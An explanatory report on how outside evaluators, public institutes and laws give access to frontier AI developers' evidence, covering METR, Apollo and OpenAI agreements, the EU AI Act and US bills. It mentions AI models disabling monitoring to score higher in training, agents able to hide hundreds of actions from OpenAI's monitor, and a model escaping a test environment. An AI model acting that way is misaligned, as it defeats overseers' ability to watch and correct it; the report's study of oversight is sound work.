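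An evaluator with access to training records, logs of internal use and incident files can check a developer's account of what happened. But she can't be sure that the files are complete. If some of a model's actions were never logged, the logs may show no problem even when there was one.

Employees can point an evaluator to evidence that the evaluator wouldn't have known to ask for. An engineer might mention an abandoned experiment, for example. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that staff "help you find your blind spots" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a 2026 story by the American broadcaster NPR, carried by Boise State Public Radio). But an employee can be mistaken or hold a grudge, so an evaluator should treat the employee's claims mainly as leads until records or another witness support them.

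The time allowed for testing affects how much evaluators can do with the rest of their access. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In a week, evaluators can run the tests they already have. With more than 20 working days, the longest period in the taxonomy, they can also write new tests for that model and rerun any that prove faulty. Failing to find a dangerous capability after a month is therefore stronger evidence that the model lacks it than failing to find it after four days.

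The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had little time for their review. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later extended this to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

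### How far a reader can rely on the result

Charnock and colleagues define three access levels that combine access to the model with access to information. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which might be enough for a minor update. AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for a model that is significantly more capable than the last. AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for a model that is a step change in capability or whose release depends on the evaluator's results. They believe the levels match the three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

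These levels describe the access an evaluator received, whereas the similarly named AI Assurance Levels, which Brundage and colleagues proposed in the same month, describe how much a reader can rely on an audit's conclusions.

- At AAL-1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues considered this the peak of practice in January 2026 and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally.
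- At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and consider risks across the whole company. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- At AAL-3, they take still less on trust and cover more of the company's systems, processes and risks.
- At AAL-4, they verify continuously and can rule out the possibility that the company has deceived them about anything significant.

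Brundage and colleagues judge that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. An auditor with an employee's laptop can read whatever the company's systems display. But to rule out deception, as AAL-4 requires, she would also have to know that there was no other copy of the model, no second set of logs and no conversation that staff had deliberately kept off the system.

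An evaluator can have excellent access to a model and still provide little assurance about the released product. Suppose a developer gives an evaluator white-box access to a model for two months, and she finds the model harmless. If she has only the developer's word that customers will get the same model, her conclusion about the product is no more reliable than that claim. To check the claim, she might need only brief access to the company's release records, which are much less sensitive than the model.

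### From the September pledges to Anthropic's terms

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to bring outside evaluators into the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on 12 September by pledging to do the same and to give evaluators "employee-like access". That month both companies also signed a White House accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), in which they promised less. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, which a company could do without letting anyone see its internal systems.

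The companies and the evaluators then disagreed about who would control publication. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. They also worried that evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals. The conflict is hard to avoid because the same fact can matter to both competitors and the public. If a new training method makes a model both more capable and more deceptive, an evaluator would struggle to explain the danger without describing the method.

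On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and publication without delay, and that evaluators disclose redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the company had recently become more open in negotiations.

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which they can challenge publicly. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and roughly the same access as an employee.

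METR is the only evaluator in the top tier so far. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic is also encouraging its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on similar risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices, and can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories. METR can say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether the removal was justified, without revealing the information itself.

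With this access, METR could check whether Anthropic does what its risk reports claim, which is a large part of what Brundage and colleagues want from AAL-2. METR can also read far more internal documents than an ordinary tester, but its access to the models themselves may fall short of AL3, the highest level, because architecture is off limits.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. If SecureBio publishes a favourable review, readers won't know whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. Anthropic is also working on an agreement with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, for model testing.

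### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the safety or inner workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise of "deep access" to internal models and systems. Depending on the assessment, this access may include source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the researchers responsible.

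| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits on access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, privileged information or model architecture | Its findings, with narrow redactions it can challenge |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | A narrow review | What Anthropic approves |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Agreed claims, models and periods; approved staff | Two reports, with redactions whose effects it can explain |
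| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | That run only, in the first phase | Its findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models and documents, for six weeks | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Few details announced | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

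METR's assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning is a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. METR will be able to test copies of the model saved during the run and read records of its attempts, and it can set its own priorities within those limits. It may well find misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed, but it will learn little about other training runs. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a much broader survey.

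Apollo Research's agreement lasts four months and covers four claims. Apollo had argued in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) that a developer must be able to make all four with confidence to continue safely: training didn't reward the model for subverting its developer, strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, the model never attempted it during internal use, and the developer would detect reasoning behind it.

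How far Apollo can support these claims depends on the records it gets. For the claim about training, it should receive code, data, rewards and the model's available reasoning, which would be good evidence. The claim that models have never attempted subversion is much harder to establish. OpenAI limits Apollo to agreed models and periods, so Apollo could say at most that it found no attempts by those models in those periods. If it saw only behaviour flagged by OpenAI's monitoring, the conclusion would be weaker still, because the monitors might have missed a successful attempt.

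### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Critics soon compared the agreements with Altman's pledge. In his newsletter, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators and its decision to act without being forced to, but said that the access was nothing like an employee's. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, the company limits whom they can speak to, and most of the projects are short. Mowshowitz added that none of the four projects examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

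Mother Jones objects that OpenAI often approves each member of the evaluator's team, and argues that a company shouldn't have the final say on much of what outsiders investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, so the magazine isn't neutral, but the terms it describes match those the evaluators announced.

OpenAI replied, in a statement to NPR carried by Boise State Public Radio, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said evaluators could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the evaluators would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

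The critics are right about the promise, because an employee can read colleagues' messages and ask them questions without first agreeing on a list of names. The agreements could still produce useful findings, since a narrow investigation with the right records can answer a narrow question well. The greater problem is that evaluators can't easily follow up on unexpected findings. If METR found signs that a problem began in an earlier training run, it would have to ask OpenAI to widen the agreement, and OpenAI could refuse.

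Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack the necessary access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo describes its agreement with OpenAI as an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

### First reports and other developers

These assessments are too recent to have produced much. Even if Apollo had started on the day OpenAI signed, its four-month assessment would run until March 2027. But METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, had already tried a similar arrangement at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI's premises, used its devices, and had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff.

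METR and Redwood tested the system that monitors OpenAI's agents and found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. This is good evidence that inside access can reveal things that tests of a released model would not. It also shows why Apollo shouldn't rely on flagged behaviour alone. The findings apply to the system as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

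OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it, and the evaluators had no right to disclose independently whether it had. They said they expected more openness in future.

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI don't appear to have published terms for embedded evaluators. But Google and Meta took part, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in a METR study of the risk that AI agents could cause harm inside the companies that build them. METR tested internal models, could see their reasoning and reviewed non-public evidence. *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a page on the aggregator site Backlist, quotes METR as saying that each company received a private report and could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public one, but had no editorial control. METR's *Featured Research* says that xAI has provided access to models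 and free use of them. This helps with testing but doesn't let METR examine the company's internal operations.

### When the evidence disappears from the report

Suppose Apollo finds that OpenAI's training rewarded subversion. In one set of exercises, a model that switched off a monitoring program finished sooner and scored higher. Apollo's draft states this conclusion, explains the scoring rule and gives 40 examples. OpenAI considers the scoring rule a trade secret and asks Apollo to remove the rule and all the examples.

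Under the terms thezvi quotes, OpenAI may redact confidential evidence behind a conclusion, but may not redact material simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo could therefore still write that training had rewarded subversion, and that readers can't check this conclusion because OpenAI removed the evidence as confidential. It couldn't describe the scoring rule, even if the rule was what made the finding convincing.

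A reader could infer that Apollo had seen evidence it found persuasive, but not that OpenAI accepted the conclusion or that the missing pages contained something worse. She also couldn't judge whether Apollo had misunderstood the exercises, so her confidence in the conclusion would depend on how reliable she thought Apollo was.

Suppose the reader had thought there was a 20% chance that training rewarded subversion, and that Apollo gets such questions right nine times in ten. Among 100 similar cases, Apollo would correctly report the problem in 18 of the 20 where it existed, and wrongly report it in 8 of the other 80. Apollo's conclusion alone would raise her estimate to 18 out of 26, or 69%. If Apollo could publish the evidence, and a second, equally accurate team examined it and agreed, her estimate would rise to about 95%, assuming the two teams' errors were independent. Because the evidence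 is redacted, her estimate stays at 69% unless OpenAI shows the evidence in confidence to someone who can do the second check, such as a public institute.

The same finding would be handled differently under other agreements. At Anthropic, METR could also say whether it thought the redaction was justified. Anthropic might also have no grounds to remove a scoring rule, which isn't obviously customer data, legal advice or model architecture. Under the summer pilot at OpenAI, the public might not have learned that anything had been redacted. In Anthropic's lowest tier, the evaluator might have been unable to publish the finding at all.

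### When the evidence comes from an employee

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo also can't publish information based on a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI confirms it in an official statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm the information, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

If an engineer told Apollo that her team had noticed the fault in the scoring rule weeks earlier and decided to leave it until training had finished, Apollo could look for a document that shows this. But the discussion may well have taken place on Slack, which Apollo can't read. Apollo could also ask OpenAI for an attestation, but if OpenAI declined, Apollo could report only that it had asked for one and not received it.

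A reader couldn't learn much from OpenAI's refusal alone. OpenAI might have declined because the engineer was wrong, because she was right, or because its lawyers feared a lawsuit. Readers would learn more if Apollo reported that OpenAI had declined nine requests out of ten, although a company that expected its refusals to be counted might try to keep the evaluator from asking.

There is a reasonable case for requiring OpenAI to confirm an employee's statement before evaluators publish it. The rule stops a casual remark from becoming a published accusation, and OpenAI may know that an employee has misunderstood a project outside her own team. But it also lets the company decide whether to confirm evidence against itself. Evaluators could instead publish the unconfirmed statement, labelled as such, with the company's reply beside it. Journalists often do this, though they usually try to protect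 the source, and in a small research team colleagues might easily guess who had spoken.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may question, although Apollo can suggest names. If someone who isn't on OpenAI's list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. So an employee who wants to report a problem without her managers knowing can't safely take it to Apollo. METR proposed private interviews to prevent this sort of difficulty.

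### The dismissals at OpenAI

Before it announced the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside investigators. All three later said that OpenAI was retreating from Altman's pledge. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, wrote that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He wrote that he asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and that nobody had a good answer.

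The stated reason for the dismissals, as thezvi paraphrases it, was that the researchers had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. OpenAI may have been enforcing an ordinary confidentiality rule, which it would need however much access it gave evaluators. Or it may have punished the researchers for being too open with evaluators. To tell which, an outsider would have to know what the three shared, with whom, and what permission they had or thought they had. OpenAI holds most of the records that would show this.

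In either case, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking openly to evaluators. An employee who is unsure what she may tell an evaluator now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs after a dispute over that question, so her safest course is to say as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing clear rules on what employees may tell evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who follows them. An evaluator could help by reporting how many employees it asked to interview and how many agreed.

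## Public institutes and legal powers to obtain evidence

METR and Apollo can see only the evidence that their contracts with developers allow. A government can pass a law that requires developers to hand over this evidence, as the European Union has done. Britain and the United States have public institutes that test frontier models, but both depend on the developer's consent, much as METR does.

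A government's request for evidence puts some pressure on a developer even when no law requires it to comply. The developer may want the government as a customer or fear it as a future regulator, so it has more to lose by refusing. But the institute's staff answer to politicians, who may prefer one finding to another.

### Britain's institute

Parliament has given AISI no legal power to enter a company's premises or demand its documents. The British government signed voluntary memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but these create no legal obligations. AISI tests whether models can help with hacking or with chemical and biological weapons, how well they act on their own, and whether their safeguards work. It publishes some of its findings and gives developers more detail in private. In 2024 it said it was not a regulator and would not declare any system safe.

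If a developer refuses access, AISI can wait for the release and test the product as a customer would. It can also tell ministers that it hasn't seen the model. When Anthropic declined to submit models in the autumn of 2026, AISI had no legal remedy.

Open-weight models are an exception. AISI and its American counterpart could assess Kimi K3 without asking its Chinese developer because anyone can download the model, but that gave them no right to its training records.

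### The American centre

The American institute is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. For most of 2026 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. It cannot compel developers to cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it test their models before and after release, and in May 2026 the institute announced that it would also work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

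The announcement was up only briefly. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, White House officials told CAISI to take it down while the government completed a new executive order on AI. In June, after the order was signed, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI kept testing models internally. These details come from unnamed people, but outsiders could see that CAISI had stopped publishing, and in August members of Congress began asking about it.

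ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center was still not publishing its research in November and had no permanent head. One director lost the job within days of his appointment in April, and his successor resigned after a few months.

Some of the centre's work still reaches the public through partners. Scale AI published a chemistry test that it developed with the centre under a research agreement. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test's 600 questions, which cover chemistry that people could use for good or harm. It kept the questions private so that developers couldn't train on them. The results show how models in general handle risky chemistry, but not what the centre concluded about a particular model before its release.

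### What is known of the classified tests

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, which interrupted CAISI's publishing, also set up a separate way for the government to examine models. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes how it should work. Security agencies develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability. If a model scores above a secret threshold, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) can designate it a "covered frontier model". A developer that has joined the scheme then gives the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model. The government also helps choose those partners, and the order contains no criteria for the choice.

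Joining is voluntary. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* points out that the order rules out reading any of its provisions as authority for compulsory licensing or approval. An earlier draft set the access period at 90 days.

The agencies had 60 days to design the scheme, and on 3 August the White House said it was final. But *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later confirmed that the document was still unpublished.

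The order's threshold concerns hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a pathogen might never meet it. Outsiders can't tell where the threshold lies, which models have crossed it, or what the agencies would do if a test result alarmed them on day 29. Under the order, the agencies could ask the developer to wait but couldn't force it to.

The government has good reason to keep its test questions secret, but less obvious reason to hide how many models it has tested. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith". Because the framework is unpublished and the results are classified, the public has little besides such faith to rely on.

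### How the EU can compel evidence

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Its strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test such a model, including by attacking it, and must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It must also keep technical documents, including test results, ready for the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

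If outside researchers publish signs that a model on sale in Europe can plan and carry out cyberattacks by itself, the Commission can take a series of steps under the Act.

The first could come from the scientific panel of independent experts that Article 68 creates. The Commission picks the members, who must be independent of AI companies, publish their interests and take instructions from nobody. The panel has 60 members, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Under Article 90, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission can then decide whether to use its powers.

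The EU's panel can ask the Commission to demand evidence from a developer, if the panel needs the information for its work and the request is proportionate. The UN panel can say that evidence is missing, but it has no similar power.

The Commission can also act without an alert. Article 91 lets it request the documents the Act requires and any further information it needs to assess the developer's compliance. It must state the request's legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines. The AI Office may talk to the developer before the request is sent, which could help identify what to ask for.

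If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. It may appoint outside experts, including members of the panel, and require access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, "including source code". This access could go well beyond the black-box access most evaluators get, but Article 92 does not mention interviews with staff.

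The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A developer that ignores a request, gives a misleading answer or refuses access to the model faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. A large developer might accept that fine to keep a damaging result private, so the power to withdraw a model from a market of 450 million people is probably the stronger threat.

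These powers have a gap where outsiders most need evidence. The Act exempts research and development on a model before it reaches the market, so a developer could argue that a model it uses only for its own research is outside the Act, even if that model is its most capable. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, says the Act's rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48. This is a fair description for a product, because its developer has to document how it was trained and tested. Developers also have until August 2027 to comply for models they put on the market before August 2025.

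### The Code's rule on outside evaluators

The EU published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show that it complies in some other way.

Under the Code's safety chapter, a developer must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model with systemic risk before release, in addition to running its own tests. The developer can skip the outside evaluation if it shows that the model is as safe as, or safer than, one already assessed, or if it has searched properly, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. If it finds nobody, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

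Both exceptions are reasonable in principle, since few teams can test for biological weapons skills and a minor update may not need a new evaluation. However, the developer first judges whether either applies. It might call a model similar to the last one because its own tests found no difference, although an outside evaluation is meant to catch what those tests missed. The AI Office can challenge the developer's judgement, but it would need to read the reasoning closely and promptly.

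After a model's release, signatories to the Code should also give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable versions of their models, including versions with few safeguards, and should not sue evaluators who test in good faith. This could help a university team that no developer would have invited.

### The requests of August 2026

The Commission used its new powers within a month. Virkkunen told Euractiv that it sent requests to developers in the last week of August (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably right, because his firm represents AI developers in Europe and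 29 August was a Saturday.

The Commission sent two sets of requests. One covered the security of models, independent external evaluations, and how developers monitor models after release. The Commission didn't name the companies that received it, and their number isn't public, but Virkkunen confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. According to the headline of cash's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Brussels asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about AI attacks. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and concerned those missing summaries and copyright. Some news reports merged the two sets, which gives the impression that the Commission is questioning 30 companies about dangerous models.

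It is also uncertain whether recipients must answer the requests. Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled them "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request and can be fined only if it gives a misleading answer. According to Mondaq, the AI Act also distinguishes simple requests from binding ones for some AI systems. But Article 91, which covers models, requires the developer to supply the information, and the Act allows fines for failing to do so. The text therefore supports the Commission's position, though a company might challenge it in court.

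In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. The requests are not findings that anyone broke the law, and the Commission has not published what it learned. It has been building secure environments for testing advanced models itself and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until these environments are ready, the AI Office would struggle to make full use of Article 92. It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing.

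### Who may see what in the United States

American lawmakers have produced so many measures, with different definitions and dates, that they are confusing to follow. They are easier to compare by who would see the evidence that only the developer holds today.

| Measure | Status | Who may see what |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | A state office receives incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use; the public sees safety plans and model reports |
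| New York's RAISE Act | Law, effective 1 January 2027 | A state office receives incident reports; the public sees safety plans |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | An independent auditor examines the developer each year |
| California SB 813 | Introduced in 2025 | Private certifiers would see what developers submitted to them |
| California AB 1405 | Introduced in 2025 | Nobody would gain access, but AI auditors would have to register with the state |
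| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | An auditor or evaluator sees what the company agrees to show |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House, under revision | Independent organisations would review developers; the public would see model reports and safety plans |

California's SB 53 is unusual because it covers models that developers use internally. A developer must regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of its own assessment of catastrophic risk from these models. The office learns things the public doesn't, but it doesn't get the logs behind the summary. New York's law requires developers to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it. Neither law would have helped with Anthropic's three break-ins until Anthropic found them in its own records.

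Illinois goes further by requiring an outside audit. But if the auditor only has to confirm that the developer followed its own safety plan, a developer could pass by carefully following a weak plan. The first audit is also not due until 2028, when today's models will be long out of date.

The two California bills show that a law about auditing can leave access to developers' evidence almost unchanged. SB 813, as first proposed, would have let developers seek certification from state-approved private bodies and use it as a defence in lawsuits. Certification was voluntary, so a developer with something to hide could have chosen not to apply. AB 1405 would let the public report misconduct by auditors, which might make audits more honest but wouldn't give auditors access to any more of a developer's files.

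The White House accord has a similar weakness. President Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and his administration has not said how it will check whether they keep their promises.

The FRONTIER Act could replace much of this. Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and others introduced the bipartisan House bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They would have to publish reports on their models, disclose safety incidents and undergo independent audits, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An independent organisation would have to decide whether the company's safety measures were rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would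 require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI supports the audits but hasn't endorsed the whole bill.

Assessing whether a company's AI poses an acceptable level of risk is harder and more useful than checking whether the company followed its plan, but it involves a political judgement. Unless Congress or an agency defines an acceptable level, a private auditor will decide how much risk the public should accept.

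The bill's effect on state laws is also in dispute. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would let stronger state laws survive, but the full text was not yet public. It is therefore unclear whether the Illinois audits would survive the federal law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a debate on 1 December, a trade group's chief executive argued for one harmonised national approach, while a Utah legislator said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and objected to a proposed three-year limit on state action.

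Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Compulsion or consent

A legal duty still binds a developer that changes its mind about cooperating. Anthropic can decline to send AISI a model, and OpenAI can refuse to extend an evaluator's agreement to another training run, but neither can opt out of Article 91 of the EU AI Act. A legal duty also applies to companies that would never volunteer.

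But a company that must answer will usually have its lawyers write the reply, and they may disclose only what was requested. Suppose the Commission asks for every report on a model's hacking ability completed before release, and the developer sends six. An engineer had also seen the model escape from a test environment, but only mentioned it in a message. Because nobody wrote a report about the escape, the developer can comply fully without telling the Commission about it. The EMA similarly lacked full trial reports on Tamiflu, which it could have demanded but apparently never requested. Fear of fines may also lead developers to write less down.

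An evaluator who works inside the company by consent might hear about the escape in casual conversation. In their summer pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood found weaknesses in the company's monitoring that an official would have struggled to describe in a formal request. Engineers who want a test to succeed can also explain how to get the best performance from their model, while a developer complying with an order might provide access but no help.

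The two approaches can support each other. If METR found inside Anthropic that the company kept a certain kind of log, and reported this publicly, the Commission could ask every developer for the same kind. The Commission's whistleblower channel could partly make up for the limits on Apollo's interviews at OpenAI, because an employee could use it without going through her managers, although EU law may not protect her job if she works in San Francisco. A developer also has less to gain by shutting out an evaluator it has already agreed to work with if it knows a regulator could demand its evidence anyway.

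Companies also consent less freely when a government is asking. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, warned that the American scheme could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, which quotes him, notes that the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that bars military contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued. A company in that position may agree to a voluntary test because it fears what else the government could do, and a rival with better connections may get an easier test. A published law would at least let a court check whether officials had treated both companies alike.

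### When a government steers its own institute

CAISI's recent history shows how a government can control what its institute tells the public without making it publish false findings. Some officials thought the director's departure in April was connected with the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, his former employer. The centre's assessments stopped appearing in June. More recently, officials asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two unnamed former officials cited by ABC News. Critics fear that the White House could now alter or soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry.

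None of this shows that anyone has altered a finding. Supporters of the new arrangement argue that a centre closer to the president could gain influence and money, and a warning about a dangerous model needs to reach somebody who can act on it. Security officials may also have good reasons to keep details of cyberattacks from the public. But while the assessments stay secret, outsiders can't tell whether the centre found nothing alarming or somebody softened its findings.

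Secrecy also makes the centre's purpose harder to explain. Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asks in Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* what role government testing plays if companies are hiring their own evaluators. One answer is that a government can test against classified threats and, unlike a hired evaluator, has no contract to lose. Other governments and the public therefore have good reason to want the centre's conclusions, but they benefit only if the centre publishes them.

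The EU's scientific panel has better formal protection, since its members may not take instructions from anyone. But the Commission selects them and decides whether to act on their alerts, and it has to weigh AI safety against the interests of European industry and trade with the United States. Outsiders might find it hard to tell if the Commission ignored an alert.

AISI could easily protect itself by publishing, on fixed dates, a list of the models it has tested and those it has requested but not received. If a minister suppressed a finding, the model would still be on the list, and Parliament could ask what AISI had found.

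## How an assessor tests a developer's claim

Suppose a developer announces that its newest model poses little risk, and an assessor has obtained some of the evidence behind that claim, by contract or by law. She then has to work out whether the evidence supports the claim, which she can do in seven steps.

1. State the claim precisely, including which model it covers, which harm, and how likely the harm is. Nobody can test "our model is safe".
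2. List the evidence the developer offers for each part of the claim.
3. Check the provenance of each item: who produced it, what interest they had in the result, and who else has checked it.
4. Look for evidence that ought to exist but is missing.
5. Run independent tests, or find results that the developer did not produce.
6. Consider what else could explain the results.
7. State a conclusion and its limits, including anything she asked for and didn't see.

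METR's review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is a good example to follow because METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the argument for it inadequate.

### Anthropic's claim and its evidence

The section under review covered "automated R&D", the danger that a model could take over scientific research and so cause a catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic claimed that this risk was very low, in any field of research, for Claude Opus 4.6 and every less capable Anthropic model. The claim is fairly precise about the models and the harm, but it gives no number for "very low".

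In rough outline, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research because it could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic treated AI research as an early sign of what models could do in other fields, so it concluded that the risk was very low everywhere.

Anthropic's claim therefore depended on whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic had tests of how well its models worked on their own, but Opus 4.6 did so well on most of them that they no longer showed the limits of its abilities, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software around it.

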